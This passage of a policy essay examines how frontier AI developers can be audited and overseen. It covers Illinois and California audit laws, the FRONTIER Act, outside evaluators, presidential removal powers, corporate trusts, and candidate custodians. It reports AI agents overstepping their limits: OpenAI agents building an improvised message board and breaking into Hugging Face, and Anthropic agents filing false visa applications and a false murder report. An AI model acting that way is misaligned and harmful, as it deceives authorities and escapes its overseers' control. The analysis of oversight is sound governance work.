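The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, but the developer can require her to read them on its premises without taking notes. Her signed report describes any serious departure from the rules, and the developer has 30 days to publish it with redactions. The state's attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy. If the developer skips the audit or breaks its own safety plan, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company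 the audit rule covers, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

The audit's main weakness is that each developer writes its own safety plan, and the auditor checks only whether the company has the required plan and follows it. A developer that promises to inspect its test computers once a year will pass if it does so, even if that is far too seldom.

California chose to regulate auditors but does not require developers to hire them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). SB 813, one of two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set out how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organisation". A verifier may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", regardless of the result. The law gives it no right of access, so it will see only what its contract allows. It must report to the state every year on its methods and funding,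 but not on what it found at any company.

A more ambitious earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish both minimum and more advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature dropped the commission. The remaining incentive is modest. If someone sues a developer for harm, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a voluntary framework.

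The companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors will then be able to sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. A registered auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. The state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. This is a simpler version of the accounting board's oversight, and it relies on complaints instead of routine inspections.

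Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that AI needs both inspectors and a written standard for them to inspect against, and that accounting shows how to get one. The body that accountants set up in 1973 to write international standards was a club for its first 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. Since 2001 its members have worked full time and given up their ties to accounting firms, and a separate foundation has paid their salaries. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

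Gadinis uses this history to argue against a government agency for AI, which he thinks the White House would control. But he also says the accountants reformed their club because a government agency had something they wanted. AI developers would need a similar incentive.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill in July 2026 that combines an Illinois-style audit with something close to a regulatory market. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a yearly audit of any frontier developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. As in Illinois, the auditor would check whether the company followed its own plan, but a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the plan.

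Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by that official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The verifier would judge both whether the company had kept its promises and whether its precautions were good enough. Its work would cover models that only the developer's staff use, including testing like OpenAI's in July.

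Several details of the bill address weaknesses in earlier systems. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't quietly negotiate changes first. The verifier would have to describe any important limit on what it could see. Officials could read the full report and challenge the redactions in the public one. They could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, a kind of back-check, but the bill doesn't make these checks random or routine. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions.

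A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with a hearing at which the government would have to justify it. An ordinary violation would cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

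| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | What the public sees | Penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | Whatever the contract allows | No findings required | None |
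| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Necessary records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer, from those with licences | Probably the developer, under rules to come | Necessary records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day, and possible suspension of the model |

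In every row of the table, the developer chooses its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act would limit the choice to licensed verifiers, but a company could still switch to a more lenient one.

The bill also asks verifiers to accept precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a judgement auditors don't normally make. A verifier would have to decide how many cured patients justify a small chance of disaster, and Dahl would have said that technical experts have no special claim to decide that. The verifier's client would naturally rate the benefits highly. A fixed limit on the risk, set by Congress or the Under Secretary, would be easier to apply and harder to manipulate.

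The bill would make verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A seriously injured victim could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because one claim over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt any small institute, and nobody would take the work. But fear of lawsuits helps keep accountants careful, and verifiers would have to be kept careful mainly by the threat of losing their licence.

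The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit rules, and the summary names the Illinois law as a target. That could leave Illinois without its audits in 2028 if the federal system were late. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

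### Evaluators inside the building

A yearly audit is a poor way to catch a problem that develops over a few weeks. At OpenAI, 60 days passed between the agents' first message on their improvised board and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. An inspector who came once a year on a random date would have had about a one-in-six chance of arriving during that time.

On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wants evaluators to have "employee-like access", which would let them read internal messages and ask engineers what an odd result means. An outsider in OpenAI's offices might have raised the alarm in May, when a team there noticed the agents' message board.

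These are promises, so no law settles who chooses the evaluators, who pays them or what they may publish, and no law penalizes a company for asking them to leave. An evaluator who expects to lose her place after a harsh report is in much the same position as Carl Bass. People who share an office for years also tend to become friends, which is partly why the NRC limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one nuclear plant. AI companies could rotate evaluators more often because the work changes faster.

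### What METR has been able to examine

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley founded by a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the best-known outside evaluators. It is known mainly for estimating the length of tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It has said that it accepts free use of AI companies' models but no payment for its evaluations. That avoids the worst of the rating agencies' conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' permission to examine their models.

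METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 shows that an evaluator can learn a lot about a model but relies heavily on the developer. OpenAI let METR read the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and responded to a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR could not check all of those responses itself. It also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

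Access has improved since then. According to Gadinis, METR had access to unreleased models at four companies at once for a month in the spring of 2026. He also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. Yet the companies still decide what evaluators may see. OpenAI, for example, chose which week of the Hugging Face affair METR and Redwood Research would examine. A financial auditor would refuse to sign the accounts if the client chose which week of transactions to show her.

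### Too few people to do the work

The shortage of qualified testers matters least for Illinois-style audits, because much of the work is ordinary checking. An accountant can find out, for example, whether a safety committee met before a release. Illinois also lets audit firms bring in technical experts as contractors. California exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its auditor rules, which should make it easier for accounting firms to enter the business.

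Judging whether the precautions are good enough takes scarcer skills. At Thomas's figure of about $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, five teams of ten would cost $50 million in pay alone. The largest developers could easily afford that, but an institute funded by donations would struggle. The shortage therefore pushes evaluators towards taking developers' money, the problem that Gujarat's central pool was meant to solve. Developers could pay into a similar pool, and an official could assign the teams.

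Strict rules on independence could make the shortage of verifiers worse. The FRONTIER Act would license only verifiers that had shown their independence from the AI industry, but the most qualified applicants would often be engineers who had just left it, some of them still holding shares in their old employer. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, as the source of California's bill. Fathom hopes for a competitive market of verifiers, but there are currently barely enough organisations to make one.

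The federal bill allows for that in a way that could defeat its purpose. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one able to take on the work. If no applicant was good enough, or if an administration didn't want the system to start, that year would never begin. Congress would at least hear about it, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own watchdog, to report every year on how many licensed verifiers exist and how independent they are.

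## Choosing, checking and removing the overseers

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would need a licence from the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would work for the president, and no one licenses the president. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives, since a clever wife would begin her affairs with them. The modern name for his worry is regulatory capture, in which an overseer serves those it oversees instead of the public.

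Politicians can also press an overseer to go easy on a donor or hard on a critic. Guarding against both political pressure and industry influence is difficult, because an official whom no politician can dismiss also keeps her job if she favors the industry.

### The terms of the job

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to have the Interstate Commerce Commission abolished. Congress had created the commission five years earlier to regulate railways. Olney explained that the public wanted supervision and that the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected it to become friendlier to the railways as it got older.

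In Persuasion, Fukuyama draws a different lesson from the same commission. It was designed to regulate railways, but Congress later gave it trucking as well, and he suspects that AI likewise needs a specialised regulator. He is probably right about the need for expertise, but a specialised regulator hears mostly from one industry. He also warns that a government short of experts tends to borrow private ones, which helps the largest companies capture it.

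The rules for choosing members are the first protection. A president who needs the Senate's consent finds it harder to appoint his friends, unless his party controls the Senate. By law, no more than three of the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, can belong to one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who sits on the international accounting standards board but no say in the standards, Gadinis explains.

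Long, staggered terms make it slower for a president to replace every overseer. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, serve 14 years each, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). One term ends every two years, so a president can count on filling only two seats in four years, though governors often leave early. The FTC's five members serve seven years, so a president would fill about three seats in the same time, a majority. For AI, 14 years may be too long. Someone appointed in 2012, when the best systems were just getting good at labelling photographs, would have served until 2026.

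For-cause protection lets a president dismiss an official only for stated misconduct or neglect. It stops him from firing an official over a decision he dislikes, while still letting him remove one who does no work.

Protecting an agency's budget from Congress does little good if the president can choose the person who requests the money. An agency that has to ask Congress for money every year can expect trouble from members whose donors it has fined, so Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau request its money from the Federal Reserve instead. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

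Requiring an agency to publish its evidence, votes and reasons discourages private favours, because outsiders can compare what it knew with what it did. An AI agency couldn't publish instructions for attacking a power grid, but it could announce each decision immediately and release the sensitive details later. The Federal Reserve, for example, publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years.

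Courts can overturn an agency decision that the evidence doesn't support, but they are more useful to companies than to the public. A developer can sue if an agency blocks its model. Other people usually can't sue an agency over its failure to act, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts should normally not review decisions not to enforce the law. An agency that fears lawsuits so has a reason to be lenient. Congress could reduce this imbalance by letting state attorneys general ask a court to make the agency explain its inaction.

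The last protection limits moves between an agency and the industry. Darleen Druyun, who bought aircraft for the US Air Force, discussed a job with Boeing in 2002 while she was negotiating a large order for its tankers. She later admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought right, and went to prison for nine months. A compulsory waiting period makes such deals less attractive. But an AI engineer who could earn $1 million a year would lose up to $2 million by waiting two years, and might refuse the government job. The agency could pay former staff while they wait.

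### Dismissals in 2025

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but he wrote only that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. Both sued, but Bedoya later dropped out to look for other work. A legal limit on dismissal helps an official less if they can't afford a year or more in court without a salary.

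On 8 May Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, and later named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general and one of his former lawyers, as her temporary replacement. KRDO reported that library staff refused to accept Blanche and that the library's website listed another official, Robert Newlen, as acting Librarian. Hayden did not challenge her dismissal.

Two days after Hayden's dismissal, the White House told Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, that she had lost her job too. The day before, her office had released a report suggesting that AI developers would probably have to pay for some of the copyrighted works they used in training, according to Fritze (2026), in *Library of Congress official Trump tried to fire can keep her job*. Perlmutter says the report was the reason. The timing supports her claim but doesn't prove it. Either way, the attempt to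 remove her could discourage other officials from publishing advice that AI companies dislike.

In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, the first member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to be dismissed by a president since it opened in 1975. Trump had appointed him in 2020, and his current term ran until 2029. The dismissal email gave no reason, but a White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Even the American Nuclear Society (2025), which wants more reactors, objected that arbitrary dismissals create uncertainty that could delay new ones.

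Perlmutter has kept her job so far by arguing that she works for Congress, not the president. An appeals court agreed, two to one. CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* reported that one of the court's judges compared the dismissal to a president trying to fire a judge's law clerk. The administration replied that she does executive work, such as meeting foreign governments about copyright. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay while the case continued, without deciding who was right.

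Congress may settle the matter first. In June the House passed a bill that would let Congress appoint the Librarian. The president would choose the head of the Copyright Office from candidates Congress recommends (Weld, 2026, *House Clears Bill Letting President Approve Copyright Chief*). A Techdirt article objected that this would make the office more political. In September a judge paused Perlmutter's case because of the bill, and in October the administration was still asking the appeals court to let it remove her (Lidgett, 2026, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

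### Why the Federal Reserve is different

Slaughter lost on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect FTC members from dismissal, overruling a precedent from 1935. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, rules on their cases itself and sues them in court, and Roberts considered all of this executive power.

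He also argued that an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics, because it tends to depend more on Congress. With the president in charge, voters know whom to blame.

That is a serious argument, and it applies to AI. If a commission approved a model that then shut down hospitals, voters couldn't remove a commissioner with years left to serve. But voters can blame a president only for decisions they know about, and the White House has kept its framework for testing AI models secret. They also can't vote out a president in his second term, because he can't run again.

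Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, based her argument on Congress's roughly 140-year history of creating independent agencies. She also asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should escape the new rule. The question arose because the Court held on the same day, by five votes to four, that the Federal Reserve could keep its for-cause protection. That decision blocked Trump, for the time being, from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom he had accused of making false statements on mortgage documents. The Court held that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before losing her post.

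Roberts based the exception on history. The first two national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816, had operated largely outside the president's control, and he saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. He also argued that a governor without protection would know that any misstep could be a pretext for dismissal, and that this would "surely weigh on him as he decided what to say and how to vote", as Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook* quotes him. An FTC member deciding whether to sue the president's friends would feel the same fear, so only the history separates the two agencies. Even the Federal Reserve's protection is uncertain, because the Court did not define "cause", and Semafor pointed out that Trump could try again.

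A new AI agency would struggle to qualify for the exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests the Court may look for precedents from the country's founding. The closest eighteenth-century equivalent to a store of dangerous AI models is probably a federal arsenal, and presidents controlled arsenals.

Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority for important decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If the president's party held three of five seats and a decision needed four votes, at least one vote would have to come from the other party. But after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss the other party's members, and it isn't clear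 that the law can still make him replace them with people from the same party, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026).

Requiring a minimum number of members can also backfire. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board spent most of the year with too few members to decide cases. A similar shortage at an AI agency would stop every release if the agency had to approve models first, but would allow every release if models could go on sale unless the agency objected.

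Another option is to put the inspectors under Congress. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. But he can't enforce the law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't control an official who does. An AI inspectorate like this could examine models and publish what it found, but someone else would have to block the models. If the inspectorate were inside the executive branch, a lack of enforcement power might not protect its leaders from being fired by the president. The dissent in *Slaughter* thought the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't fine anyone, was at risk too.

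### Sunstein's commission

Sunstein proposed his AI Regulatory Commission on 11 September 2026, less than three months after the ruling. It would have five members because he thinks a group deliberates better than a single head and brings in more points of view. It would investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, make rules and impose fines, and courts would review its work. It could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, and might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of opening, perhaps with a secret version. He is unsure whether it should license developers and whether they should fund it.

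He would like the commission to be independent, to reduce political pressure, but thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress has the power to make it so. This is because the commission would need to make rules and fine companies to be useful, and the Court called those powers executive. Without them, the commission might keep its independence, but developers could ignore it.

Sunstein's fallback is for the president to promise publicly to dismiss members only for cause. Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce the promise, though breaking it would look bad. But a president would be most tempted to break it over a decision he cared about, which is when members would most need its protection. The promise also wouldn't bind his successor.

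I would put more weight on the commission's duty to explain itself than on the promise.

If members had to publish their votes and reasons within days, a president could still dismiss them, but the public would already have read their decisions, as happened with Perlmutter's report.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

A president can't dismiss a company's directors, so a custodian inside the company avoids the problem in *Slaughter*. OpenAI tried this first. It began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2023 the non-profit's board, which had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, still controlled the business.

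On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave the public no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computers, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors left the board.

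A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Gadinis argues the episode proves that a company's charter can't restrain its chief executive unless someone outside inspects what happens. The directors did lack information. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

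They also lacked a regulator as an ally. The nuclear industry's own inspectors had one in their dispute with the managers of Peach Bottom, because the NRC was keeping the plant closed. OpenAI's staff could threaten to continue the same work at Microsoft the following week, a threat that would have been weaker if they had needed a regulator's approval to do it there.

Internal reviewers can be more effective on smaller decisions. According to Gadinis, a Microsoft team that reviews sensitive uses of AI has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. It can refer hard cases to the chief executive, so it works as long as he supports it.

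### A foundation and a trust

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about 26% of the company and can appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, made OpenAI agree that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety.

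The attorneys general give the Foundation some of the outside support that the old board lacked. But when the reorganisation took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, and people rarely dismiss themselves. The committee's chairman sat only on the Foundation's board, and more directors like him would make the Foundation a better check on the company.

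Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, keeps the two groups further apart. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they hold a special class of shares that at first let them choose one of the company's five directors, and later a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors can't replace a trustee for making decisions they dislike. The public also has no way to replace a trustee who neglects the job.

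The trustees don't decide on individual models. If they thought Anthropic was about to release something dangerous, they could complain to the directors or, in time, choose different ones. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they might face a revolt like the one against OpenAI's board. It could come from staff who own shares and from Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic and supply its computers.

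Shareholders can also change the trust. They normally need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough majority can alter the trust's powers without it. Anthropic defends this rule as a way to correct mistakes in an experimental arrangement, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. The rule is reasonable for an experiment, but it means the trust can overrule investors only while enough of them accept its powers.

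### Ninety-nine people chosen by lot

Elections and appointments both favour people who want power. Ancient Athens instead filled most public offices by lot, and several modern governments have used a version of this called a citizens' assembly. Organisers pick members at random, usually adjusting the mix to match the population by age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations.

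Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Of the members who voted, 64% wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reasons. Politicians had avoided the subject for years, but they held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. A recruiter found seven replacement members for a later session through acquaintances instead of at random, so somebody also has to check that members are chosen at random.

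France's assembly on climate change was less successful. President Macron had promised to pass on its members' proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 proposals and weakened others. The 150 members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. An assembly can't make a government listen unless the law requires the government to respond.

Lobbyists find such a body hard to capture, because they don't know beforehand who will be on it, and members have no careers in the industry to protect. The experts who brief the members have more influence, so they need to be chosen as carefully as the members are.

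An assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, a question Dahl thought experts had no special right to answer. It might decide, for example, that a model able to break into hospital networks should stay restricted until most hospitals have repaired the flaws it finds. Engineers would then test whether a particular model had that ability. The assembly could hear secret evidence in private, as American grand juries, also drawn from ordinary citizens, already do. But checking 99 people for access to military secrets could take months, and those who passed might no longer be typical of the public. Five weekends is also too long when an agency has to decide within days whether to suspend a model, so the assembly would have to set the rules in advance.

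### The volunteers who hold the internet's keys

When you type a bank's web address, your computer looks up the number of the bank's machine in a worldwide directory. Since 2010 the top level of that directory, called the root, has carried a digital signature so computers can detect a forged entry. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the master key for the signature in secure devices at two sites, in California and Virginia.

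ICANN's staff can't normally use the key alone. Each site has seven volunteers from around the world, who hold the keys to deposit boxes containing smartcards. At least three of them must take part to switch on a device. Seven more people hold parts of a backup. About four times a year, volunteers and staff meet, follow a published script and broadcast the ceremony online.

Splitting control this way makes abuse much harder. If each of the seven volunteers at a site has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.4%. A custodian could split control of a model's weights in the same way, so that copying them out of the data centre would require three of seven holders to agree.

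But the ceremonies are slow. In February 2020 a safe wouldn't open, and ICANN needed a locksmith and several extra days. When the pandemic stopped travel two months later, some volunteers mailed their keys to staff, who held the ceremony on camera and prepared nine months of signatures instead of three. ICANN could do this because it knew long in advance what it would need to sign, which overseers would not know in an AI emergency. If each of seven key holders had a 50% chance of reaching a site within a day, at least three would arrive in time only about 77% of the time.

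The volunteers also check only that everyone follows the script, not what the directory should contain. This takes care but little expertise in the underlying decisions. Holders of an AI model's keys could confirm that the required tests had taken place and that the right officials had signed the release, but they couldn't tell whether the tests were any good. Their different nationalities also wouldn't protect them from the government of the country where the computers are. Both of ICANN's sites are in the United States and subject to American courts.

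The rule for stopping a model should be the opposite of the rule for copying one, because stopping too late is dangerous and a pause is easy to reverse. Any one of the seven holders could be allowed to halt a release for a day while officials reviewed her reasons. If each holder had a 5% chance of raising a needless alarm, about 30% of safe releases would be delayed by a day.

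## Who could hold the role for AI

ICANN had already been coordinating internet addresses for 12 years when engineers needed an organisation to keep the internet's master key. No organisation has a comparable position in AI. Several could do part of the job, and the table rates them as of early December 2026.

A candidate has expertise if its own staff can find a model's dangerous abilities, and access if they can examine models before release. It is independent if it is free from pressure by developers and politicians. It has public legitimacy if the people a model could harm have good reason to accept its decisions. The ratings are judgements, and the evidence for them follows the table.

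| Candidate | Expertise | Access to models | Legal power to stop | Independence | Public legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Highest | Complete, for their own models | Complete, for their own models | Very low | Low |
| US testing centre (CAISI) | Good, but few staff | Early, by agreement | None | Low | Moderate in the US |
| UK AI Security Institute | High | Early, by agreement | None | Moderate | Moderate in Britain |
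| Intelligence agencies | High on hacking | Early, by agreement | None | High from developers, none from the president | Low |
| New US regulator | It would have to hire | Up to Congress | Up to Congress | Weak against the president | Potentially high in the US |
| EU AI Office | Moderate | Can demand it for models sold in the EU | Yes, within the EU | Fairly high | High in the EU |
| UN scientific panel | High in research | None | None | Fairly high | Broad |
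| Shanghai organisation | Unproven | None to American models | None | Low | Limited outside its members |
| US-China dialogue | Depends on who attends | None | None | None from the two governments | Low elsewhere |

### Developers and their blind spots

The company that trained a frontier model knows it best and can switch it off fastest, as Anthropic did in June. But developers can be slow to notice what their models are doing. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk (2026). A model also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. Anthropic detected these incidents at the end of September, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, about four months after the first visa application.

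The applications did no harm, because the State Department processed none of them. An outside overseer might not have spotted them sooner, but it would have had less reason to leave awkward test records unread, and it could have asked the other developers to search theirs. Trusts and foundations can make a developer's leaders more careful, but they don't give the public any say.

### The testing institutes in Washington and London

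The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In the spring of 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, which is a lot of experience for a centre with $10 million a year. But the public can't judge the quality of the work because officials have not said which models they tested, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*.

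The centre also has little protection from politicians. Congress has never given it permanent legal standing, so the administration could close it without asking Congress. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up shares in Anthropic to become the centre's director. The administration pushed him out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A former employee's loyalties are a fair concern, but Burns had given up the shares, and few people who have never worked for a developer know how to test a frontier model.

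Britain's AI Security Institute is the better-funded of the two. The government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute in November 2023, and used the money to hire researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute has shown some independence by publishing a universal jailbreak it found in an OpenAI model. But its ministers have other interests. On the day in February 2025 when they changed its name from "Safety" to "Security", they also announced a partnership to use Anthropic's models in public services.

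No British law requires an American developer to give the institute a model. Conner asks whether the White House's unpublished testing framework, which the institute may not be allowed to read, prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose its access.

### The spies' advantage

The National Security Agency (NSA) knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian regulator is likely to. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, its director decides which models fall under the voluntary 30-day review. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security develop the classified test of models' hacking ability used to make that decision, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking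 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials also help choose which partners get a model after the government, and the Cato Institute's Juan Londoño fears this power could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

An intelligence agency has its own conflict of interest, because it may want to use the flaws that a model finds. The NSA kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. After thieves stole the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April. Many organisations had not installed the fix by May, when the WannaCry malware used the flaw to disrupt about a third of NHS trusts in England.

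If the NSA controlled a model that could find thousands of such flaws, it would have to decide each time whether to tell the software's maker. The agency is well qualified to test models' hacking ability, but that is a reason to have it advise a custodian rather than serve as one. It also has no special expertise in biology or in judging whether a model obeys instructions.

### A regulator that Congress has yet to create

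Congress could give a new American regulator the access to models and the power to stop them that the testing institutes lack. The regulator's legitimacy would come from a public law rather than a private agreement. But the White House opposes the idea. Its March 2026 national framework excluded a new federal agency for regulating AI, according to Jurnalul.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but not by enough to override a veto. Unless Trump changes his mind, a law creating a regulator may have to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010. On that timetable, an AI regulator would open in 2030, so improving existing bodies is the realistic option for the next three years. A new regulator could start faster if it took over CAISI's staff, much as the NRC started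 with the AEC's.

### Brussels can order a recall

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model directly or through outside experts. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

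No other candidate outside the companies has this combination of access and legal power. The Office is weaker on staff. It had about 125 people in 2025, and many of them worked on matters other than testing frontier models, such as promoting European AI. It can hire outside experts, but it would be competing with everyone else for the same small group of people.

The Office doesn't depend on developers for money, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments approved the law it enforces. That gives it a strong claim to legitimacy in Europe, though a much weaker one elsewhere. It still faces political pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American technology companies. The Commission might hesitate to recall an American model if retaliatory tariffs would hurt carmakers in Germany.

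Developers can also avoid the Office by not selling in Europe. Few would want to give up the market for long, but they could delay a model's launch there by a few months. The Office could then keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it couldn't protect Europeans from an attack by someone using the model in another country.

### Panels and dialogues

The UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They review published research once a year, but they cannot recommend particular policies or cover military uses of AI. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026. The panel could help governments agree on what the evidence shows, as the UN's climate panel has done, but a yearly review comes too late for decisions about individual models.

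China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, a year after its premier, Li Qiang, proposed it. The organisation's stated aims are to coordinate countries' rules and help poorer countries benefit from AI. Those poorer countries have a real grievance, because American developers and officials decided who got the best security tools in 2026. But American developers have no reason to show their models to a body that China founded, and China has not indicated that the organisation will inspect Chinese laboratories.

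The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents. The channel could be useful even without inspectors. If an American developer's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing what had happened before anyone there mistook it for an attack. But neither government can use the talks to stop the other's developers.

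### What six companies promised in September

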